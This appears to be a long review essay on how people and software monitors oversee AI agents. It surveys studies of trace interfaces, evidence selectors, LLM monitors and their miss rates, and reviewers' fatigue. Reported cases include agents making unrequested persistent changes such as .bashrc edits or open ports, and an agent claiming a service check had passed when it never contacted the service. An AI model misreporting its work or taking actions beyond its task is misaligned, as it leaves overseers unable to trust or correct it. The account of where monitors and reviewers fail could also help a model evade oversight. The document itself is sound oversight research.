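| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

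The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with either interface, and that the two additional correct judgements with the new interface came entirely from fewer false alarms. Participants did find errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface.

Confidence also became less informative. With the original trace, participants were much surer (by 1.4 points) when they accepted a right answer than when they accepted a wrong one. With the new interface, they were about equally sure in both cases, so feeling unsure would no longer have helped someone decide which answers to double-check.

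Because the study was small, the researchers reported effect sizes with 95% confidence intervals, which give a range of plausible values for each effect. They used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores and then corrects for small samples. For confidence in wrongly accepted answers, the averages differ by 1.18 points and the typical spread is about 1.34, so g is 0.88 before the correction and 0.85 after it. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

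| Effect of the new interface on | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when catching a wrong answer | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, all answers | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Only the last interval excludes zero, and only barely. Its calculation also assumes that the 22 judgements are independent, although some must have come from the same people. The interval for accuracy is wide enough to include a large improvement or a moderate decline, so the study neither found a clear gain in accuracy nor showed that there was none. The evidence that people found errors faster is uncertain for the same reason.

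As in the second study, the researchers prepared the annotations by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a wrong answer could still be marked with green ticks. They suspect that these ticks reassured people, which would plausibly explain the rise in confidence. One participant was wary of how absolute the ticks looked: "It just seems like it's 100% confident".

Participants also tended to check the parts that were easiest to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Each successful check could still make them more confident. In one task, the agent reported that no film with Isabelle Adjani met the user's criteria, although *Nosferatu the Vampyre* did. A reader could confirm every fact on the screen and still not discover the missing film. One participant said they had to trust that the agent's search was complete because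 they could check only individual facts.

Better displays do not always make people more confident. *ReTrace* (2025) compared two visual displays of an AI's reasoning with the raw text and found similar confidence with all three. But participants judged 16 or 17 of 18 answers correctly with each display, so the tasks were too easy to show much difference in accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents were about equally confident across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely. More generally, people's confidence may be a poor guide to whether they have missed something.

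### An earlier experiment with apartment prices

Researchers had already found that showing people more of how a system works can make them worse at catching its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but only some saw how the model calculated them. In its simplest version, the formula was:

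price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The formula worked reasonably well for ordinary apartments. To test whether people would notice a large mistake, the researchers invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula gives $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000, or about $1.5 million. That is far too high, because the model adds the full $350,000 for each bathroom even when the layout makes little sense.

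In the fourth experiment, seeing the formula kept people closer to the model's mistaken prediction, even though the formula gave them the information needed to work out what had gone wrong. People who saw it estimated the price at $1.43 million on average, while those who saw only the prediction estimated $1.32 million, according to the final version of the paper, published in 2021. The same pattern appeared in the first two experiments.

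The formula did help people understand the model. In the first experiment, participants who saw the simple formula guessed the model's predictions with an average error of $132,000, compared with $206,000 to $261,000 in the other groups. Participants who saw a longer formula with eight factors had the largest error, even though they had the most information about how the model worked.

The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment. They tested this by telling some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Their average estimate fell to $1.27 million, whether or not they could see the formula. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who later saw the formula did no worse than the others. So showing the formula did no harm when something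 else led people to look closely at the apartment.

The evidence on confidence is weaker. In the first experiment, people who saw the simple formula were a quarter of a point more confident in the model's predictions, on a five-point scale, than people who knew only that it used eight factors. The second experiment found no significant difference.

A formula also differs from an agent's trace in that it explains how a model reaches all its predictions, whereas a trace records one run and may contain the mistake itself. Someone checking the aquarium task might find the guessed ticket price in the trace, but people could spot the problem with the apartment only by looking at the apartment.

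### The case for better traces

Participants in the third Magentic-UI study could use a web browser without restrictions, and many did the task themselves. A person who looks up the museum's prices and works out the saving does not need either interface to judge the agent's answer. This may have made accuracy similar with both interfaces, hiding a benefit of the new one for people who relied on it. It could equally have hidden some harm, since people who did not redo the task might have trusted the green ticks even more. Several participants said they would not put in so much effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

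The studies also tested one kind of judgement, whether the answer to a question was correct. Peng and Li's participants instead looked for actions such as an edit to .bashrc, which a good record can show directly, and they found more of them with AgentTrace. The accuracy gain that Zhao and colleagues found was in looking up facts about a run. A display could help with both tasks without helping anyone notice that the agent had overlooked a film.

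Some evidence suggests that explanations can improve people's judgement of an AI's work. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, people evaluated plans more accurately when the AI explained them, while their trust hardly changed. Letting the AI refine its plans showed signs of raising trust without making people's evaluations more accurate. The effect of a display may therefore depend on whether it gives people something to check or just makes the work look more careful.

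Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues want to keep traces but make the important details easier to reach. They also want traces to show what did not go into an answer, such as sources the agent did not consult or approaches that led nowhere. They suggest adding features that make people stop and think before accepting an answer.

The list of assumptions already partly achieves this. One participant said they had to read a lot of the original trace to find out what the agent had assumed. With the new interface, they could see at once that the agent had chosen the most common dog breed when others were available. Several participants expected such lists to be more useful in everyday life than in the study, and some wanted to change an assumption and have the agent redo the work.

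The agents in the second and third studies ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. Newer models have since overtaken both, so current agents would probably make fewer of these errors. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect people to keep reviewing agents' work even as models improve, because users often have preferences they did not state or decide what they want only after seeing a result. A better agent might find the aquarium's youth price, but the family would still need to tell it whether they planned to visit at weekends.

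## The view that software should choose what people check

Peng and Li are more optimistic about traces than Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, but both teams expect a person to look through the traces. Supporters of a third view doubt that anyone can keep doing this run after run, however good the display is. They want software to go through the trace first and pick out the few decisions and pieces of evidence that a person should check.

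*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited supply that every alert reduces. If a program sends a reviewer five hundred actions a day, the routine ones use up attention that the reviewer needs for the dangerous one. People may also direct their attention poorly without guidance. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which people overseeing a coding agent missed silent defects because they ran generic checks that could not reveal them.

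### How oversight wears down the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue their own goal while approving actions, checking results and anticipating side effects, and the agent produces material faster than they can read it. Most requests for approval are harmless, so people stop paying attention to what they approve. The agent also does the work that would have kept their skills fresh, so someone who has left their shell settings to an agent for a year may no longer see why a line in .bashrc matters. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, observing that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

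Mitchell and her co-authors also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approval to train and evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident, skimmable summaries, which would make the next user even less careful.

This is a position paper with no experiment of its own. Much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation or AI use, including a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Overseeing agents for months could plausibly have similar effects, but the paper mainly cites developers' own accounts as evidence. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns something to evaluate, whereas an agent acts.

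They propose six groups of remedies:

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | People record their own judgement before they see the agent's |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work and presents all its changes together, after software has checked whatever needs no human judgement |
| Behavioural monitoring | An organisation plants known errors to see whether reviewers catch them |
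| Training | People regularly do the task without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | The reviewer does not benefit from approving the work |

Of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose, decision design is closest to selective display, because it treats expert attention as scarce. But they consider better tools necessary but not sufficient, since no interface can cure the fatigue of a long session. Several of their other remedies need an employer, and someone running OpenClaw on a laptop at home has no colleague to take the next shift.

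### Picking out the pages behind an answer

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) first measured how much of a trace a reader needs. Two researchers went through 96 runs by web agents and marked the steps that someone would have to see to verify the answer. They marked 297 of the 1,177 steps, about 25%. In the rest, the agent was mostly loading homepages, scrolling, following searches it later abandoned, or trying things that failed.

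The HANSEL system tries to find the useful part of an agent's log automatically. It converts the log into a standard list of steps, each with what the agent saw, its reasoning, its action and the web address. It then groups consecutive steps at the same address into a page. HANSEL gives these pages, the user's request and the agent's answer to a language model, which selects the pages and details the answer relied on. HANSEL reopens each selected page, repeats the agent's searches and filters, and highlights the selected details in red.

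The user can work in the reopened page. In one run, the user wanted the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searched in nearby Highland Park. A user who notices the wrong location can correct it on the page and keep the student filter and price sorting.

The researchers had marked 211 of the 497 visited pages as evidence. HANSEL selected 227 pages, with a precision of 80.2% (the share of selected pages that were evidence) and a recall of 86.3% (the share of evidence pages it selected). These figures imply that it found about 182 evidence pages and missed 29.

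Zhang and her co-authors then gave 14 people eight finished tasks each, half of them with wrong answers. Participants used HANSEL for four tasks and an ordinary chat display with source links for the other four. Both interfaces included the step-by-step trace. Participants had five minutes to submit the correct answer, so they had to correct the agent's errors as well as notice them.

| Measure | Chat display | HANSEL |
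|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the agent was wrong, of 28 | 17 (60.7%) | 19 (67.9%) |
| Correct answers when the agent was right, of 28 | 25 (89.3%) | 27 (96.4%) |
| Average time for a correct answer | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The differences in time and confidence were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. Similarly, people using the Specification-based interface found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not clearly more accurate. Zhang and colleagues warn that people may trust the selected evidence too much. Some of their participants checked that the agent had taken the expected actions, then accepted the answer without checking whether it had carried them out correctly.

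### Linking claims to evidence

In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) also work backwards from the agent's conclusions, but they keep the whole run and add a map to it. LEDGER runs alongside OpenAI's coding agent Codex and has three layers. For the bottom layer, ordinary software copies messages, commands and outputs from the session. A separate AI agent groups these records into units of work, such as a command with its output, and then groups the units into phases, such as inspecting files or validating a result.

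The second agent also draws labelled links to show that a command *uses* one file and *produces* another, a change is *checked by* a test, or a finding *supports* a claim. A reader can start from a claim in the agent's final message, follow the links to the work behind it and open the original records.

In one example, Codex added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks. Its final status reported one passing test run. The map showed that Codex first tested the main behaviour, then considered what should happen when a point on the route does not exist, fixed that case and tested it separately. A reader could therefore see which test supported which part of the claim.

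Kim and his co-authors present two such examples and no user study, so it is unknown whether LEDGER helps people find anomalies. Starting from the agent's claims also works better for some anomalies than for others. Someone who starts from "the project now runs" may find the test that confirms it without seeing the edit to .bashrc. LEDGER lets readers start from a changed file instead, but they would first have to decide that .bashrc was worth checking.

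### Finding choices the agent never mentioned

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, look for decisions that the user never had a chance to consider. They use a monitor, a language model that reads an agent's work and names choices the user should verify. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, tests monitors on three kinds of software problem, with 100 examples of each:

- **SpecGAP:** The researchers deleted 484 requirements from task descriptions but left the finished code unchanged. The monitor has to notice what the code settles and the description leaves open.
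- **SilentSwap:** They made 500 changes that contradict the documentation but still pass the existing tests, such as scoring answers by similar meaning when the documentation requires an exact match.
- **FeedbackTrace:** They took real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees only what came before the objection. In an illustrative case, the agent's cleanup of a session risks deleting data that the user wanted to keep.

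Sun and his co-authors also organised the evidence before the monitor read it. Fixed rules divide the agent's trace into message paragraphs and tool calls with their results. They then group each user demand with the actions and responses that followed, and arrange these groups by task. The monitor reads the organised trace, names the decision that most needs checking and cites one or two pieces of evidence.

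A separate test measured false alarms by having three models each judge 50 FeedbackTrace sessions with a decision worth raising and 50 without. The last column below gives d′, calculated with the earlier formula, as a measure of how well a reader tells the two kinds of session apart.

| Monitor | Trace | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Original | 90% | 88% | 0.1 |
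| GPT-5.6 Luna | Organised | 94% | 84% | 0.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Original | 50% | 40% | 0.3 |
| Kimi K3 | Organised | 58% | 30% | 0.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Original | 46% | 36% | 0.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | Organised | 54% | 16% | 1.1 |

Organising the trace helped all three models. Luna had the highest detection rate, but it flagged almost everything, so it would save a user little reading. GLM-5.3 was best at distinguishing the sessions that mattered from those that didn't, but it still missed nearly half of the ones that mattered. If 10 sessions in 100 contained a decision worth raising, it would flag about five of them along with 14 harmless ones. The models did better on the code problems. With organised evidence, GLM-5.3 detected 76% of the SilentSwap examples with a 12% false alarm rate.

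A monitor can correctly flag a session without finding the right decision in it. In the main FeedbackTrace test, the monitors were told that every session contained a decision to find. The eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 37% to 61% of sessions with the organised trace, compared with 34% to 55% with the original. All eight ran with reasoning off or set low, so these figures may understate their ability. Sun and colleagues examined three models' failures on FeedbackTrace and found that the relevant events were always in the monitor's input. The models had overlooked them or misjudged their importance, much as people do.

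People also don't agree on what a selector should find. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers judged which of 125 agent actions were risky and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

Sun and colleagues had Codex review its own work using a version of their method, but they did not test whether monitors help people. They ran each of five tasks twice, once with the review and once without. In one task, Codex without the review reported that a check of an online service had passed, although the software had reused a stored response and never contacted the service. With the review, Codex told the user that the live connection remained unverified.

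### What happens when the selector misses something

A selector can leave people worse off if they stop looking elsewhere. Their overall detection rate is

*sh* + (1 − *s*)*u*,

where *s* is the share of anomalies the selector shows, *h* is the share of those that the person recognises, and *u* is the share of the remaining anomalies that the person finds anyway. Suppose a person would find 45% of anomalies alone, and a selector shows 54%, of which the person recognises 80%. If they look at nothing else, they find only 43%. If they still find a fifth of what the selector missed, they find 52%.

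Code reviewers seem to search less widely when software points them to specific places. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers to review programs containing planted problems. Developers who started from a review written by ChatGPT concentrated on the places it mentioned. They found more minor problems than developers working alone, but they did not find more of the serious ones or save time. They were also no more confident, so selected evidence does not always reassure people.

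What software says about items it has not flagged may affect how many problems people miss. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) had 152 students search mammograms for cancers, with software that flagged two-thirds of them. Overall, students missed more of the unflagged cancers than the flagged ones, and this gap was larger when the software put a message on every image, such as "Cancer Absent", than when it marked only suspicious ones. One of the four experiments showed the opposite gap, which the researchers could not explain. Students missed the fewest cancers when the software said "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the others. For an agent's trace, this suggests flagging doubtful steps without putting a green tick on the rest.

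*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* shows how a selector can improve people's overall judgement and still cause more misses. Radiologists read 758 examinations, half of which showed cancer. With AI support, they found 284 of the 379 cancers, down from 307, but correctly cleared 326 of the 379 healthy cases, up from 255. Their d′, which measures how well they told the two apart, rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, but they also became more reluctant to report a cancer. For people checking an agent's work, fewer false alarms could justify more misses when the errors are harmless, but might not when an error leaves a network port open.

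### Keeping the full trace one click away

Designers of these tools reply that people can still consult the full record, as HANSEL allows. Kim and his co-authors call LEDGER's map "an audit aid rather than a source of truth" because the AI that draws it can omit links or get them wrong. Their interface shows the original records and a log of how the map was made, so readers can tell an agent's error from a mapping error.

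People may still not open the record. In the HANSEL trials that ended with a correct answer, participants went first to the selected evidence 96% of the time and to the full trace 4% of the time. None began by doing the task themselves in a browser, whereas people did so in about a quarter of the trials with the chat display. In half of the HANSEL trials, though, participants later opened a browser to check further.

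A selector can also make missing evidence obvious. One agent named a wheelchair-accessible bar near a Philadelphia museum from "domain knowledge", without visiting any page that supported the answer. HANSEL would have no evidence pages to show, which should make a user suspicious. Kim and colleagues want future versions of LEDGER to emphasise unsupported claims and unchecked files in a similar way. But a missing entry warns readers only when they expect one, and they would not expect one for .bashrc.

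Mitchell and colleagues would also test the arrangement while people use it, by planting errors and comparing summaries with the raw logs. The apartment-price experiments give some support to their proposal that people commit to a judgement first, because seeing the formula did no harm to people who had already written down their own estimate. Zhang and colleagues suggest prompting users to inspect particular evidence before they accept an answer. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them work harder. The extra work also uses some of the attention that selecting what people check was supposed to save.

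## How detection depends on what the screen shows

A better display can prevent only some of the ways people miss an anomaly. The edit to .bashrc might never appear on the user's screen, or it might appear as one line among sixty. But the user can also read that line and do nothing, look into it and draw the wrong conclusion, or understand the problem and fail to fix it. The table gives an invented example of each.

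| Where the anomaly is lost | The .bashrc edit |
|---|---|
| Never displayed | The summary reports that the project runs, and the log leaves the edit out |
| Displayed but buried | The edit is one line of sixty, between two package downloads |
| Seen but not tested | The user reads the line but doesn't open a new terminal to see what has changed |
| Tested but misread | The user opens a terminal, sees an unfamiliar version of Python start, and assumes it was always there |
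| Recognised but not fixed | The user deletes the project folder, which leaves the new line in .bashrc |

An anomaly has to get through all five stages before anyone puts it right, so the share that users fix is a product:

share fixed = displayed × noticed × tested × understood × repaired

Each term is the share of anomalies that get through that stage, out of those that reached it. If every term is 80%, users fix 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of anomalies. An interface that displayed every anomaly and got users to notice them all would raise this to only 51%. Detection doesn't depend on the last term, because someone can flag an anomaly without being able to repair it. Some users also skip a stage, such as one who knows shell settings well and may understand the new line on sight, without testing anything.

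### Faults in code that passed its checks

Dissanayake and colleagues studied the later stages in *Looks Fine to Me*. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, several of whom judged an agent's work mainly by whether it ran. One had stopped checking closely until the AI cited a nonexistent article, which the participant said "snapped me out of it". The researchers therefore designed an experiment in which an agent's code could run, pass its tests and still be wrong.

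The 36 participants were programmers aged 19 to 35, most of whom rated their Python skills as intermediate. Each completed six short tasks, such as adding up members' charges or merging overlapping class times. In each task, the participant asked a coding agent to write one function. The screen showed the agent's code in an editor, next to a chat with the agent and an area for running the code on the participant's own examples. Participants could open a list of the requirements with one click.

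Participants also had to run automatic tests, called pre-merge checks, and could not hand in the function until it passed them. The researchers explained that these checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

The researchers controlled what the agent wrote. Each participant did six tasks. In two, the code was correct. In another two, it had an obvious defect, so the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. Participants did one task of each type, saw how their three solutions had turned out, and then did one more of each type.

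Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%), even though the screen showed everything relevant and a single short function has few places where a fault could be. The researchers used messages, test runs and code edits to work out how far each case got.

| Stage reached | Cases | What happened to the cases that stopped here |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | 6 relied on the pre-merge checks alone |
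| Did some extra checking | 65 | 23 checked only in a general way |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 40 | 5 looked at a risk other than the real one |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 5 did not see what the evidence meant |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 4 did not manage to fix it |
| Fixed it | 26 | |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a check aimed at a particular risk, which brings the total to 28.

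The billing task shows how these checks differ. The function had to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds as well. For a member with a $40 charge and a $40 refund, it would return $40 instead of zero. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its work, might not reveal this. Testing a cancelled charge would check a real requirement but miss the error, because the code handled cancellations correctly. The participant had to test a refund or spot the mistake in the code.

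General checking accounted for more than half of the 43 misses. It can feel like real work because the person runs examples, reads output and talks to the agent. One participant said, "I mostly copied the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases." Another, with the same kind of information on the screen, noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters, ran that test, and found the defect.

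Of the 40 cases with a relevant check, 26 (65%) ended in a fix. If all 71 cases had included a relevant check and the same share had ended in a fix, participants would have fixed about 46 defects instead of 28. This rough estimate is probably optimistic, because some defects were much harder to think of than others.

| Task | Silent defect | What reveals it | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund for one member | 9 of 12 (75%) |
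| Tags | Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" again when sorting | The same tag with different capitals | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Waitlist | Keeps a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first-listed status, not the latest | Readings that arrive out of order | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Attendance | Drops a member who attends a second class | One member in two classes | 3 of 12 (25%) |
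| Conflicts | Merges classes that run back to back | One class that starts exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 (8%) |

The rates for individual tasks are rough because each task had about 12 attempts. But the editor showed the Conflicts defect, a "<=" where the code needed "<", about as directly as an interface could. To see that it was wrong, a participant had to ask what should happen when one class ends at ten and the next starts at ten.

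Knowledge of programming seems to have helped people fix the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

The paper gives no false alarm rate for the 72 tasks in which the agent's code was correct, so general distrust of the agent may account for some of the catches.

### Confidence, effort and fading alertness

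After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they chose 4 or 5. Their average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they had missed it. Average confidence was 4.08 on the Conflicts task, which all but one participant got wrong.

After participants saw their first-round results, their average confidence on silent-defect tasks fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09, which was not a statistically significant difference. They did fix more defects, 18 of 35 in the second round compared with 10 of 36 in the first. They were no more likely to do extra checking, which they did in just over nine in ten cases in both rounds.

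Participants became better at understanding what they found. In the first round, they recognised the defect in 11 of the 15 cases where they had produced evidence that revealed it, compared with 19 of 20 in the second. More of their checks also addressed a relevant risk, but that increase could have been due to chance. The improvement may be partly due to taking part in an experiment. One participant who had failed a task began to suspect "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly, but people using an agent at home are not usually told which errors they missed.

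Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and these ratings were more informative than their confidence. The ratings averaged 4.14 when participants caught a silent defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught. The ratings were less useful for comparing people, because someone who generally gave high ratings had not necessarily checked more than someone who gave low ones.

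Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not, although some of the extra time must have gone to the repair. When they fixed the defect, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), possibly because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably show whether a participant had caught the defect. An interface that used clicks and keystrokes to measure how carefully people review could therefore rate busy but shallow checking as careful.

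A visible failure may make people more alert to later defects, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious defect, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty. The gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, but they treat the finding as suggestive. If it holds more widely, it is a problem for people who oversee good agents, because most of the tasks they review will follow a successful one.

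### Oversight while the agent is working

The programmers could take their time over a finished function, but someone supervising a web agent may have only a few seconds to react before it moves to another page. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of supervision with 48 people on live websites. It compared four strategies that differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person was involved.

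The choice of strategy more reliably affected how many problematic actions people encountered than whether they could correct them. The agent took problematic actions less often with plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's ability to stop a visible problematic action as much. Participants did not rate any one strategy best on every measure.

This distinction affects how to read any study that counts only the damage at the end. Suppose an agent takes ten problematic actions under one strategy and five under another, and its user stops 40% of them in both cases. Six get through under the first strategy and three under the second. The second strategy is safer, but the user is no better at detecting anomalies under it.

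Participants' accounts suggested that whether they intervened depended both on having a stop button and on recognising, while the agent was still working, that a risky moment needed their judgement. A screen can show the agent filling in a form without indicating that this form, unlike the previous five, needs the user's decision.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines what people notice while they watch an agent work. Dark patterns are manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked box that shares the user's data or a false claim that an offer is about to end. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, and gave 22 people a task on each site. The participants did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's web agent Operator on the other eight. They did not know the study was about manipulation.

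In the supervised tasks, participants watched a recording of Operator working, with its written plan beside a view of its actions. They could pause the recording, let it continue if they approved, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent.

People avoided the manipulation more often when they supervised Operator. The average of the 16 avoidance rates was 85%, compared with 72% when people worked alone. The rate rose for ten designs, stayed at 100% for four and fell for two. (The paper's text reports an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, apparently counting the four ties.)

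Operator was partly responsible for this success. In an earlier test without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. A supervisor could usually avoid the manipulation in those 11 tasks by letting the recording play, so the other five are a better test of human judgement.

| Manipulative design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising Operator |
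|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected settings | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |

Supervision helped with four of these designs, but people still avoided the manipulation only 54% of the time on average. Each figure comes from about 11 people, so the drop for registration may be due to chance.

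Participants avoided more manipulation when supervising the agent than when working alone, but they noticed less of it. They reported seeing no manipulative design in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone, a small difference of about 12 answers in 176. Tang and colleagues attribute this pattern to cautious supervision. Many participants ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and so avoided the manipulation without identifying it.

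The interviews also suggest that participants focused narrowly on what the agent had selected or opened. Four people said they had looked only at the product the agent selected, and two had inspected only the browser tab it opened. "I did not even see other ones," one said of the alternatives. Another participant approved the agent's choice of bin bags, then looked at the website again and realised they might be a smaller size.

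The layout also made supervision harder. Eight participants described switching between the plan and the live view, and often missed actions because the screen changed too fast. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One assumed that it had picked the cheapest product, but couldn't tell from the screen. People have less attention for the website while they are working out what the agent is doing.

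The recording may have exaggerated this narrowing, because participants could not scroll down or open another tab while Operator worked. But a trace has a similar limitation because it follows the agent's path. A better bin bag further down the page appears in the record only if a screenshot includes it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw the same problem when their agent never scrolled to the appetizer section of a recipe site, so the trace did not show readers information that was available on the web.

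### Three differences between AgentTrace and its baseline

In the main evidence for traceability interfaces, Peng and Li's participants identified 76% of the planted actions with AgentTrace and 42% with a chat-style summary and a log. The 34-point gain is large, but the two conditions differed in what information they showed, how they arranged it and whether they highlighted risky steps.

The difference in information is the hardest to assess. Peng and Li describe the baseline log as "simplified", but do not report what they removed or whether every planted action was still there. They write that AgentTrace helped people notice actions that would "otherwise have disappeared into a long textual summary", which suggests that at least some of those actions were in the text. But if the log left out the open network port, participants could not have found it there however carefully they read,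 and part of the gain would reflect only the missing information.

AgentTrace also added records of the authority for an action and what triggered it, which could help a participant decide whether the action was suspicious even if both displays mentioned it.

The second difference is that AgentTrace sorted the run into its five views, so participants did not have to search a log for the lasting changes.

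The third difference is highlighting. AgentTrace's timeline can mark certain kinds of step as risky, such as shell edits and open ports, and the test scenarios included these kinds of step. The paper does not specify which planted actions were marked in the version participants used. If most were, participants may have followed the marks instead of judging for themselves what was risky.

Some of the questions also matched the layout of AgentTrace. Participants had to say whether the agent had touched anything outside the project folder or left persistent changes behind, and AgentTrace had a view for each. They also earned recovery-planning points for naming the kinds of item that the persistent change summary lists. The result is still useful, because a user cleaning up a computer would benefit from the same list, but copying items from a list requires less understanding than working out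 what needs attention.

To find out which difference mattered, researchers could compare four versions of the same run:

| Version | Contains every planted action | Arranged in views | Marks risky steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified log | Uncertain | No | No |
| Complete log | Yes | No | No |
| Views without marks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Views with marks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Comparing each row with the one below it would show the effect of completeness, then arrangement, then highlighting. Peng and Li compared a version like the top row with one like the bottom row, so their 34-point gain could come from any mix of the three. If completeness produced most of the gain, developers could get much of the benefit by publishing a fuller log. If highlighting did, the benefit would depend on how well software can identify risky steps in real runs, where nobody has planted them. Researchers would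 also need the false alarm rate for each version.

Zhao and colleagues kept the categories of information the same and still found that accuracy rose, so how the information is arranged probably helps people look up facts about a run.

Yan and colleagues changed the arrangement, but VibeTrace also has red marks and shows the connections between steps. They added the connections because experienced users of coding agents had complained that logs show isolated symptoms, such as a failed command, but not their causes. People answered more questions correctly with VibeTrace, but it is unclear from the study whether the diagram, the red marks or the connections were responsible.

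AgentTrace therefore probably helps by making side effects visible and easy to find, but we don't know how much each of these contributes. The study provides less evidence about the later stages, because participants described what they would inspect or undo but did not test anything on a real machine or carry out a repair.

### What a display can expose

The evidence favours displays most when the anomaly is itself a recorded event. If an agent adds a line to .bashrc or opens a port, a complete and well-organised record can show the action. If the anomaly is a wrong result, however, the record may contain only actions that look normal.

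| Anomaly | What a display can show | What the user still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested side effect | The change and whether it remains | A judgement about whether the task required it |
| Action steered by a third party | The web page or skill that led to the action | Some reason to distrust that source |
| Silent assumption | The assumption, if the agent or other software identifies it | The facts or preferences that the agent lacked |
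| Omission | The pages or sources the agent did not cover | An idea of what a complete search would include |
| Mistake in otherwise normal work | The output, and which tests the agent ran | The requirement, and a test that could reveal the mistake |

The middle column becomes harder to fill towards the bottom of the table. Software can find a changed file by comparing the machine before and after the task, but to report an omission, it needs information about what the agent should have looked at. Similarly, the interface could have shown participants in the Tags task that no test had used capital letters, but only if someone had connected the requirement to that kind of test.

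Dissanayake and colleagues propose displays of this type but did not build or evaluate one. They suggest that an interface could explain what a passed check does and does not establish, point out untested requirements, and help the user design a revealing test. Their results suggest that this would address the most common cause of failure, which was checking the code without targeting a particular risk. But it would not be enough for everyone, because in nine cases participants had the revealing evidence and either misread it or failed to make the repair.

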